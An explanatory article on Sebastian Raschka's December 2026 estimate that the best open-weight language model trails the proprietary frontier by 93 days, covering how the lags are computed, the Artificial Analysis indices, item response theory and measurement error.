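# Sebastian Raschka's measurement of how far open-weight models trail the frontier

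## Open-weight models, proprietary models and two ways to measure a gap

A large language model is a program that generates text and computer code. Nearly everything it can do depends on numbers called parameters or weights, which the developer sets during training. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Others keep the weights private and sell access to proprietary models. Proprietary models have mostly held the highest test scores, and open-weight models have reached the same scores some months later. Published estimates of this delay differ by a factor of about three, depending on how it is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher and author Sebastian Raschka (2026) arrived at 93 days for the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026.

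Buyers want to know how far open-weight models trail the frontier because a slightly weaker model may do their work for much less money. Investors want to know because the lag helps them estimate how long a company that spends heavily on a new model will have the market to itself. Governments care because nobody can recall weights once they are public, so the lag is roughly how long a dangerous new capability, such as breaking into computer systems, stays with a few companies that can monitor their users and cut them off. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the lag for that capability at six to seven months as of October 2026.

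### Open-weight, open-source and proprietary

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and, with enough hardware, run. The strongest at the start of December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of a personal computer. Most people who use a model of this size will therefore rent it from a company with the right hardware, which need not be Moonshot. TechNode also reported that Huawei has announced support for running the model on its own chips.

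Kimi K3.1 Pro was not yet an open-weight model when Moonshot first made it available through its API, a paid interface through which other programs send requests to a model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried it through the API on 23 October. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights twelve days later, on 4 November.

People often loosely call such models "open source". In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Nathan Lambert (2026) keeps that term for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, so that other researchers can repeat or alter the training. A current example is Olmicro, a family of five small models from the research institute Ai2. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the release of 30 November 2026 includes the training data, the code, the evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints,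 which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Complete releases are rare among the better-known models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the recipe for its training data, which the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Some developers, such as Nvidia with its Nemotron models, publish much of their training data but not all of it, which is why Lambert treats openness as a spectrum. Licences vary too. The MIT licence, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses, permits almost anything, while the licence of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, requires companies that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot above a threshold of $20 million. Measuring the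 gap in days ignores these differences, because a model counts once its weights are released, whatever its licence and whether or not its data is ever published.

A proprietary model, or closed model, is one that people can use only through its developer's products or paid interface. The leading example is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. When Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot charged a quarter as much, $2 and $10. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, but only to organisations it has approved for work in cybersecurity or biomedicine.

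### Benchmarks and the frontier

Any comparison of this kind needs a score from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. On GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, a model's score is the share of problems it gets right.

As models improve, a benchmark can become too easy to tell them apart. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) describes GSM8K as fully saturated, meaning that all or most models have effectively solved it. A mediocre model and an excellent one then both score near the top, and the gap between them seems to vanish. A test that is too hard also fails to separate models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), an analysis of 324 open models, takes its scores from an index built on today's difficult tests, and models from 2023 do so badly on it that their order is partly noise. The index ranks Solar Mini, a small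 model from that period, above several that were plainly stronger, so the analysis leaves Solar Mini out of the history.

One remedy is to change the tests as models improve. The research firm SemiAnalysis did this by dividing the history into eras, setting the best result of each era to 100 and scaling the other models to it. In the first era, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 over four tests and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 averaged 39.9. That gap of almost 36 points describes 2023, but it can't be compared directly with a gap from a later era, when a score of 100 is harder to reach. Other groups combine many tests into one long-running index. Some use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of models together. Raschka took his scores from a long-running index, the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis.

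The frontier is the best score that any publicly available proprietary model has reached so far. It stays flat until a company releases a better model, then jumps. On 3 December 2026, the frontier on the Progress Index was 368, the score of Claude Fable 5.2. This definition excludes models that a company uses only internally or sells only to customers it has vetted, so the frontier can be lower than the score of the best model in existence.

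### Points and days

Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337 that day. The simplest measure of the gap is the difference in scores, 31 points. The other is the number of days since the release of the first proprietary model to score 337 or more, which is Raschka's figure of 93.

yaroslavvb puts the time gap as a formula, D − T. D is the date on which an open-weight model with score S appeared, and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model had reached S or better. The result is the lag at release, and it stays fixed afterwards. With today's date in place of D, the same subtraction gives the current lag, which grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Raschka's 93 days is a current lag.

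A gap in points is meaningful only on the scale of its own index. Mozilla's September 2026 edition has the best open model three points behind on one index and five behind on another. Raschka's 31-point gap is on a third index, so it does not imply that the gap had grown tenfold by December. Months are the same unit on every index, which is much of their appeal. It helps to have both measures, and Epoch AI reports both. Over the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed by four months on average, or by 8 points on Epoch's own index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

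The gap in points and the gap in months can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows. Suppose the frontier has been rising by 2 points a month and stands at 100 on 1 January, when the best open-weight model scores 88. That model is 12 points behind, and six months behind because the frontier passed 88 six months earlier. Proprietary developers then speed up to 5 points a month, so the frontier reaches 130 by 1 July, when a new open-weight model scores 110. The gap is now wider in points, at 20, but shorter in time, at four months. The frontier then stalls for half a year while open-weight models improve, reaching 125 on the following 1 January, which narrows the gap to 5 points but lengthens it to seven months.

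| Date | Frontier | Best open-weight model | Point gap | When the frontier reached that open-weight score | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 100 | 88 | 12 | 1 July of the year before | 6 months |
| 1 July | 130 | 110 | 20 | 1 March | 4 months |
| 1 January, a year on | 130 | 125 | 5 | 1 June | 7 months |

Between the first two dates, the point gap widens from 12 to 20 while the time gap shrinks from six months to four. Both can happen because the time gap is the point gap divided by the frontier's average speed over the period the gap covers, and that speed rises from 2 points a month to 5. In the second half of the example, the frontier stops advancing, and the point gap falls to only 5 while the time gap grows to seven months.

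Which measure matters depends on who is using it. A buyer who picks the open-weight model on 1 July gives up 20 points of performance, up from 12, and is right to feel worse off. A government that wants to know how long a capability stays exclusive will find that this period has fallen by a third.

The two measures also respond to different events. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 five days after Kimi's weights came out, the point gap widened immediately. The time gap did not change, because the first proprietary model to score 337 was still the same one. A better proprietary model never lengthens the time gap on the day it appears, however large the jump, but it does leave open-weight models with more catching up to do.

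Because the best proprietary score rises in steps, a small change in an open-weight model's score can also change its measured lag by months. Suppose proprietary models scored 100 on 1 January and 120 on 1 June, with no releases in between. An open-weight model that scores 100 on 1 July is six months behind. If it scored 101, it would be one month behind, because the first proprietary model to score at least 101 is the one from June. One point changes the lag by five months, and scores are not accurate to one point. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, is 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. A single lag in days looks more exact than the score it is based on, so an average over many dates or models is safer.

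### Looking back and looking ahead

A time gap of this sort measures how long ago frontier models first reached the level that open-weight models match today. Many readers will instead want to know when open-weight models will match today's frontier, and it is easy to misread "four months behind" as "there in four months".

Reading the backward-looking gap as a forecast can mislead. In the invented case, the gap is four months on 1 July, which would suggest an open-weight model scoring 130 by 1 November. By the following January the best open-weight model has reached only 125, so the actual wait is more than six months, and its full length is still unknown.

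The forward-looking question can be answered for older frontier levels. The frontier reached 110 on 1 March, and an open-weight model reached it on 1 July. Those four months are both the wait that someone asking in March wanted to know about and the lag that someone looking back in July would find. Only the date attached to the interval differs. The wait for the frontier's current level has not ended, so it cannot be measured yet.

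Averaging recent waits does not solve this problem. A frontier level reached two months ago can enter the average only if an open-weight model has already matched it, so its wait can be at most two months. Levels that no open-weight model has matched yet are left out, so the most recent part of the record would show open-weight developers closing in even if they were not. Recording each gap under the date it closed avoids that bias, so a backward-looking figure for this month can be compared with one for last year.

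Any statement about how long open models will take to match today's frontier is therefore a forecast, and forecasts of this gap have a short and discouraging record. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (June 2026), Jamie Dborin extended the trend in the look-back gap on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index until it reached zero, on the date in his title. For that same date, Raschka counted a gap of 93 days using the company's other index. Lambert was more cautious in *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in 2026. He expected that open models would not keep up in every area, and thought it very unclear when the balance between open and closed models would settle.

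## How Raschka counted the days and what he found

Raschka usually explains how language models work, through his newsletter *Ahead of AI*, his courses, and his books on building one from scratch. His short analysis of the gap consists of a chart, a few paragraphs and the figures for two current leaders. He published it on 3 December 2026, and it covers May 2024 to December 2026.

Raschka began by explaining that "today's cryptography announcements" had made him curious about the gap. He didn't say which announcements, but he very probably meant a US government warning about encryption and technology companies' response to it. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA and two other US government bodies warned on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The three bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate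 and widespread threat". The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies backed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported this about three hours before Raschka posted. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), issued a statement on the same subject on 3 December, but about seven hours after his post.

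Raschka did not say how encryption relates to open-weight models. He presumably meant that if proprietary models can now find weaknesses in encryption, the lag is a rough guide to when anyone will be able to download a model that can do the same.

### The procedure

Raschka needed scores he could compare across two and a half years. Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index was a poor fit because the company changes the index's tests between versions. The switch to version 5 on 27 October, for example, raised proprietary models' lead over open-weight ones from 3 points to 12 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Raschka instead used the Progress Index, which the company launched the same day. Artificial Analysis's *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate of general capability across the company's tests.

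For each open-weight model on his chart, he then did the following.

1. Take D, the day on which the developer made the weights public.
2. Take S, the model's score on the Progress Index.
3. Find the first publicly available proprietary model that scored S or more. Its release date is T(S).
4. Subtract the second date from the first.

Lag at release = D − T(S)

This is the same subtraction as in yaroslavvb's analysis, but T is written as T(S) because the date depends on the score. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, D is 4 November 2026 and S is 337. The first proprietary model to score at least 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September. The lag at release is therefore 64 days.

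The lag depends on the choice of D. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), and using that date would give a lag of 52 days. Artificial Analysis was already listing the model as the top open-weight model on 27 October, while noting that the weights were not yet available. Raschka instead used the date the weights came out. Among proprietary models, he counted only those the public could use, and he noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

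T(S) is the date a model was released, regardless of when it was tested. The Progress Index began only in October 2026, so the scores for models from 2024 and 2025 are retrospective. Raschka's figure of 71 days for a model from July 2024 relies on the index as it stood in late 2026, and nobody could have found it on a leaderboard at the time.

To say how far behind open-weight models are today, he replaced the release date with the current date:

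Current lag on day t = t − T(B)

Here B is the best score any open-weight model has reached by day t. Raschka also calculated this figure for American models alone, with B as the best score of an American open-weight model.

### The lags

Raschka found that, at release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed the frontier by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130, Kimi K3 by 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro by 64, and Amazon Ergo by 175. He described several flagship releases as roughly two to six months behind at launch.

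The six-month figure comes from Ergo alone, which trailed the frontier by 175 days. The other four lags run from 64 to 130 days, or about two to four months. Ergo was not the best open-weight model when it was released, since Kimi K3.1 Pro already had a higher score. The 175 days measure the lag of one strong American model, and a buyer with no preference about the country of origin could already download a model closer to the frontier.

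For 3 December, Raschka gave scores as well as days. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's level 177 days earlier, while Kimi trailed the frontier by 93 days. He concluded that the Chinese and American open-weight leaders were about three months apart by this measure.

### Working the dates backwards

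Raschka's five lags are easy to check against release dates. The first proprietary model to reach a given score must have set a new record, because every earlier one scored lower. Subtracting each lag from the date the open model's weights became public should therefore give the release date of a record-setting proprietary model. All five lags give the exact date of a major release.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release | Date counted back to | Proprietary model released that day | Basis for the match |
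|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | Inferred from the date |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | Inferred from the date |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Inferred from the date |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Raschka names it |
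| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Raschka names it |

Raschka names the proprietary model only for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, and other sources support both dates. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced on 1 September that Claude Fable 5.1 was generally available. Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December. *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5* dates Fable 5's public release to 9 June.

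For the other three he gives only the number of days, so the matches in the table are inferences. The Kimi K3 match rests on two well-documented dates. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Ninety-five days earlier is 23 April, the release date of GPT-5.5 in Epoch AI's table of models. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day, so we can't tell from the date alone which of the two Raschka counted from.

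DeepSeek-R1's overall score matched that of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. R1 was also a reasoning model, so the match is plausible. DeepSeek went further and presented R1 as comparable on reasoning tasks to the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. If R1's overall score had matched the full o1's, its lag would have been less than two months instead of more than four.

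The 71-day lag for Llama 3.1 405B needs the most caution. Raschka counted it from the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, the month in which his chart begins. If his series of proprietary scores starts with GPT-4o, 71 days is the longest lag he could have found for Llama, because the series has no earlier model to match it with. On SemiAnalysis's average of four tests, Llama scored 86 and GPT-4o scored 95.5, and the open-weight model that drew level with GPT-4o was DeepSeek V3, five months after Llama. An older proprietary model may well have reached Llama's level before GPT-4o did, in which case the true lag was longer than 71 days.

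### Three months between the Chinese and American leaders

Proprietary models first reached Ergo's score on 9 June and Kimi K3.1 Pro's on 1 September, 84 days later. Those 84 days account for the three-month gap between Raschka's figures for the two models, 177 and 93 days. The gap is therefore the time that proprietary developers, in this case Anthropic, took to get from Ergo's score to Kimi's.

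The time American open-weight developers took to match Chinese ones is a separate measure, and it may be much shorter. Ergo, the American model that scored 323, came out 27 days after the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The previous Kimi, K3, had not reached 323, since it matched a proprietary model from April and no proprietary model scored that high before June. Other Chinese models came out between the two Kimis, and one of them may have passed 323. If none did, American open-weight developers took 27 days to match Chinese ones at that score. They had still not matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's own score of 337 by 3 December, 29 days after its weights came out.

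Both ways of counting are legitimate. The 84 days measure how far apart the two models are on the path that proprietary models have already taken. The 27 days are closer to what people usually mean when they say one country's developers are behind another's.

### How 64 days became 93

Raschka's post gives two easily confused lags for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days and 93 days. According to a note under the chart, 64 days is the lag when the weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days is the lag 29 days later. Raschka also writes that Claude Fable 5.1 came out "64 days ago", which was true on 4 November but not on the day he wrote.

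Over those 29 days, Kimi's score was still 337 and Claude Fable 5.1 was still the first proprietary model to reach it, so T(B) stayed at 1 September while the date moved on. The release of Ergo did not change B because Ergo scored lower than Kimi. If no better open-weight model appears, the current lag will reach 100 days on 10 December.

The current lag grows by one day each day and falls only when a new best open-weight model comes out, so a plot of it over time has a sawtooth shape. Each drop equals the time proprietary models took to get from the old open-weight record to the new one.

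The weights of the two Kimi models, for example, came out exactly 100 days apart. Suppose no other open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3 in that time.

| Date | Event | Current lag, if no other open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| 15 September | None | 145 days |
| 4 November, before the release | None | 195 days |
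| 4 November, after the release | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| 3 December | Raschka publishes his analysis | 93 days |

The lag would have climbed from 95 days to 195 over the 100 days, averaging about 145, and then dropped by 131 days to 64. The drop equals the time from GPT-5.5 on 23 April to Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The two lags at release, 95 and 64 days, would on their own have made open-weight models look much closer to the frontier than they were on most days.

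The 195 days are hypothetical because other developers kept releasing models. On 27 October, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash topped Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index among models with released weights. If they also beat Kimi K3 on the Progress Index, each new record will have interrupted the lag's growth. Still, the lag is lowest when a record-setting model is released, so measuring it then understates the typical lag between releases. The understatement averages half the time until the next record, which is a few days if records come every week or two and 50 days if they come every hundred.

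This affects comparisons both with other people's numbers and within Raschka's own results. Epoch AI's figure of four months for early 2026 is an average over time, which includes the climbs, so it should be longer than an average of lags at release even if both came from the same scores. Among Raschka's results, Kimi K3 trailed the frontier by 95 days at release and Kimi K3.1 Pro by 64, so Moonshot's newer model was a month closer. Comparing K3's 95 days with K3.1 Pro's other figure of 93 days, which is not a lag at release, would make it look as if Moonshot made no headway between July and December.

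### Limits of the design

Raschka chose which releases to include, calling them major releases without giving a rule for what counts as one. Such a selection will tend to favour models that did well, since disappointing ones are less likely to be remembered as major. yaroslavvb avoided this problem by including all 23 open-weight models that beat every earlier one on the Intelligence Index, and found lags at release from 2.2 to 9.8 months. The longest lag was for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, which only matched Claude 3 Opus. Raschka gives no figure for DeepSeek V3 in his text, but he gives a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months, for DeepSeek-R1, released less than a month later. Part of the difference may come from the use of different indices, but a reader who saw only R1's lag would think open-weight models were much closer to the frontier that winter than a reader who saw both.

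He also relied on a single index, and one overall score can hide very uneven abilities. Amazon published results for Ergo and its rivals on several tests. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, both ahead of two leading proprietary models, Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Kimi scored 35.7 and Ergo 21.3, while Opus 5.5 scored 61.2 and GPT-6 Astra 67.9. A company that wants a model to write software and a laboratory that wants one to analyse data would reasonably disagree about how far behind Kimi is, and the 93-day average may not be accurate for either of them.

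Raschka doesn't say how precise the scores are, although a small error in one can shift a lag by months. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 323 instead of 337, about 4 per cent less, the first proprietary model to match it would have been Claude Fable 5, and Kimi's lag at release would have been 148 days instead of 64. The post has no error bars, so a reader can't tell whether an error of 14 points is likely.

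Raschka also did not fit a trend, although Dborin had done so in June using the same backward-looking method. In order of release, Raschka's five lags are 71, 130, 95, 64 and 175 days. The last and longest is Ergo's. Without it, the lags fall steadily from DeepSeek-R1 onwards, which could suggest that open-weight models are catching up. There is a good case for leaving Ergo out, since it never held the open-weight record, but that leaves only four points, and the first may be too low.

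Larger datasets also conflict on whether the gap is widening or narrowing. yaroslavvb found that it was widest around December 2024 and has been narrower since. According to *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025.

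## The index behind the count

The Intelligence Index did not suit Raschka's count because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the index's tests as models master them. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) lists the seven tests that made up the index in early 2025: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, LiveCodeBench, SciCode, AIME and MATH-500. Only Humanity's Last Exam remains in the current version, in revised form.

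Most of the turnover in the index's tests came in 2026. Version 4, released in January, lowered top scores from 73 to 50 or below, as VentureBeat reported, although the models themselves were no worse. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) added two tests and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of scientific reasoning questions that had become too easy. Version 5, released on 27 October, added two tests, revised three and removed three.

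Counting days from the published scores would give badly wrong results across such a change. For example, an open-weight model might score 45 just after the switch to version 4. The first proprietary model with a published 45 would have earned it on the older, easier tests, perhaps a year or more earlier. The open-weight model would seem to trail by that whole period even if it was only weeks behind.

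One way around this is to score every model on a single version. yaroslavvb did so with version 4.1, though the order of the 2023 models was noisy. Too few older models have version 5 scores to do the same with that version. Only 15 of the 110 entries in Raschka's (2026) online gallery of language-model designs had a version 5 total in his data from 2 November. Globaia, a website that had used the Intelligence Index to chart progress since 2023, switched to Epoch AI's index that month because version 5 covered only the newest models.

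### What version 5 contains

The current index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, with each category worth a quarter of the total. The weights and sizes below come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Category | Test | Weight | What models have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 tasks from simulated business projects that last several weeks |
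| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 workflows across business software such as email and spreadsheets |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 tasks on long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 changes to real open-source projects |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 tasks on a computer's command line |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 scientific research tasks on a command line |
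| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 research-level physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | 3,000 factual questions, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not making up answers |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 very hard questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge |

The four categories have equal weight, so the total is close to a plain average of their scores. Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. These average 26.05, and its official total is 26.0.

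AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, like those used in chess, instead of a percentage. Judging models mark each submission and also compare submissions in pairs, and the rating is calculated from the results. To include the rating in the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812, the highest at the launch of version 5, counts as 65.6 per cent.

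The kind of work tested has changed as well as the difficulty. In early 2025 the index consisted of exam questions, mathematics and programming problems. At least 60 per cent of version 5 comes from tests in which a model acts as an agent, working through a task in many steps with tools. A single scale covering both years has to treat an exam from 2025 and a simulated office project from 2026 as measures of the same ability.

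### What is known about the Progress Index

Artificial Analysis describes its Progress Index as measuring language-model capability on one scale that stays consistent over time, so that people can compare models released years apart. The company estimates the scores with item response theory from results across its evaluations, and shows each model at its highest-scoring effort setting.

An effort setting controls how much computation a model uses on a problem before it answers. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. Raschka's lags therefore compare models at their best, with little regard to cost. A company that runs its models at a cheaper setting could find a different gap.

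The company's short descriptions of the Progress Index omit details a reader would need to check it: which evaluations go into it, what fixes the scale, how large the margins of error are, and how a model from 2024 gets a score if it was never run on the newest tests. Without these details, a reader can't tell what a score of 368 means by itself, or whether the 31-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro is large.

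Epoch AI has documented a similar index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in detail. That documentation is a good guide to how item response theory works, though Artificial Analysis may have made different choices within the same method.

### How item response theory works

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark as an exam. The model has one unknown number, its ability. The benchmark has two, its difficulty and its slope. Together they determine the score to expect:

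Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100 per cent. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent.

Suppose a model has ability 140 and a benchmark has difficulty 130 and a slope of 0.1. The model is 10 points above the difficulty, so its expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × 10)), or about 73 per cent. On a benchmark of difficulty 150 with the same slope, the model is 10 points below the difficulty, and its expected score is about 27 per cent.

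The curve also shows why an easy benchmark stops being useful. Two models with abilities of 180 and 190 would score 99.3 and 99.8 per cent on the benchmark of difficulty 130, a difference that a single mislabelled question could hide. On a benchmark of difficulty 185, they would score 38 and 62 per cent.

A benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model must gain about 35 points of ability to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, but only about 13 points on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at ranking models of similar ability near that difficulty, while WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

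Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. This works even when some models were never tested on some benchmarks, provided that scores from other models and benchmarks connect them.

An invented example has two models and three benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1. The older model was tested on the easy and middle benchmarks, and the newer one on the middle and hard ones. We set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 130 and work up to the harder ones.

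1. The older model scores 73 per cent on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 10 points above 130, at 140.
2. It scores 27 per cent on the middle benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 150.
3. The newer model scores 73 per cent on the middle benchmark, so its ability is 160.
4. It scores 27 per cent on the hard benchmark, whose difficulty must then be 170.

| Model | Easy benchmark (130) | Middle benchmark (150) | Hard benchmark (170) |
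|---|---|---|---|
| Older model (140) | 73% | 27% | Not taken, 5% expected |
| Newer model (160) | 95% expected, not taken | 73% | 27% |

The hard benchmark comes out 40 points harder than the easy one, although no model took both. The only link between them is the middle benchmark, so an error there would shift everything above it. Real indices have many more links. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but has only 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible pairs. It excludes models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because they link the rest of the data too weakly.

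The choice of 130 in the example was arbitrary. The predicted scores would stay the same if we added 1,000 to every ability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved the slopes, so the scale has to be set by convention. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to zero and its slope to one, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. Epoch AI's public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

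### Why stretching the scale leaves the days alone

A count in days avoids this arbitrariness. To find the first proprietary model that matched Kimi K3.1 Pro, Raschka only had to know which models scored at least as high as Kimi and when they came out, so he never used the size of the difference in scores.

Rescaling the scores would not change how many days Kimi trails, as long as every model stayed in the same order. If Artificial Analysis doubled every score, Kimi would have 674 and Claude Fable 5.2 would have 736. The point gap would double to 62, but Kimi would still be 93 days behind. If the company instead doubled only the distances above Amazon Ergo's score of 323, Kimi would move to 351 and Fable 5.2 to 413, but the first proprietary model to match Kimi would still be Claude Fable 5.1.

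Uneven stretches of this kind are a real problem in measuring AI progress. Epoch AI notes that when it launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the METR time horizon, which rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. A steady rise in the index would then correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon. People can disagree about which curve better represents progress and still get the same lag in days if both scales rank the models in the same order.

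### When a small error moves the count by months

Errors in the index matter more when they change the order of the models. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents about 26 days of progress on average. Its 90 per cent intervals for four record-setting models from September 2024 to April 2025 are 2.8 to 5.1 points wide, equivalent to 10 to 19 weeks of progress at that average pace.

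The effect may be much larger or zero in any single case, because the frontier rises in steps. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o1 set a record of 142.67 on 17 December 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set the next record, 144.63, on 31 March 2025.

| Score of the open-weight model | First proprietary model to match it | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| 142.6 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 196 days |
| 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 March 2025 | 92 days |

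A tenth of a point changes the lag by 104 days, and o1's own interval runs from 140.9 to 143.7. A large error would not change the lag for a model farther below o1 but still above the previous record of 136.64. An open-weight model that scored 137 would have the same lag as one that scored 142.

Kimi K3.1 Pro may be close to such an edge, since Raschka describes it as on par with Claude Fable 5.1 at release. If Kimi is slightly better than Fable 5.1, the match moves to a later proprietary model and the lag falls below 64 days. If Kimi is slightly worse, the lag probably stays the same, because Fable 5.1 would still be the first model to match it unless Kimi were no better than the previous record holder. For a model that only just matches a proprietary one, a small error is therefore more likely to have made the lag too long than too short.

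Some of the uncertainty comes from the size of the tests. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and Kimi solved 67 per cent of them. If we treat those tasks as a random sample of similar tasks, the standard error is almost 6 percentage points. For a test with 3,000 questions, such as AA-Omniscience, it is less than one point. Combining tests reduces this kind of error, but we can't say by how much unless Artificial Analysis publishes margins of error for the Progress Index.

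Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* measures the lag from the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than the best open-weight one. An open-weight model does not have to beat a proprietary score outright, so the difference between 142.6 and 142.7 does not cause a jump in the measured lag. For the model that scored 142.6, Raschka's rule counts from the release of o1 in December. On the same scores, Epoch AI's rule would start at least 103 days later. It would count from 30 March or later, because o1 held the record until then and was not significantly better.

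For either rule, the important quantity is the chance that one particular model is better than another, which a separate interval for each model does not give directly. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, lists direct comparison between models and better-justified uncertainty estimates among the benefits of Epoch AI's new statistical method.

Scores can also change after the count. Epoch AI refits its whole index as new models and benchmarks come in, and Globaia warns that earlier scores can move by a few points. A refit that moved a score across a step would change a model's measured lag at release, which should be fixed. If Artificial Analysis refits the Progress Index in a similar way, repeating Raschka's count next year could give a different number for DeepSeek-R1.

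### One number for many skills

Item response theory in this form assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true but adopted the assumption for simplicity. It works fairly well, since their fit explains on average 81 per cent of the variation in results for benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

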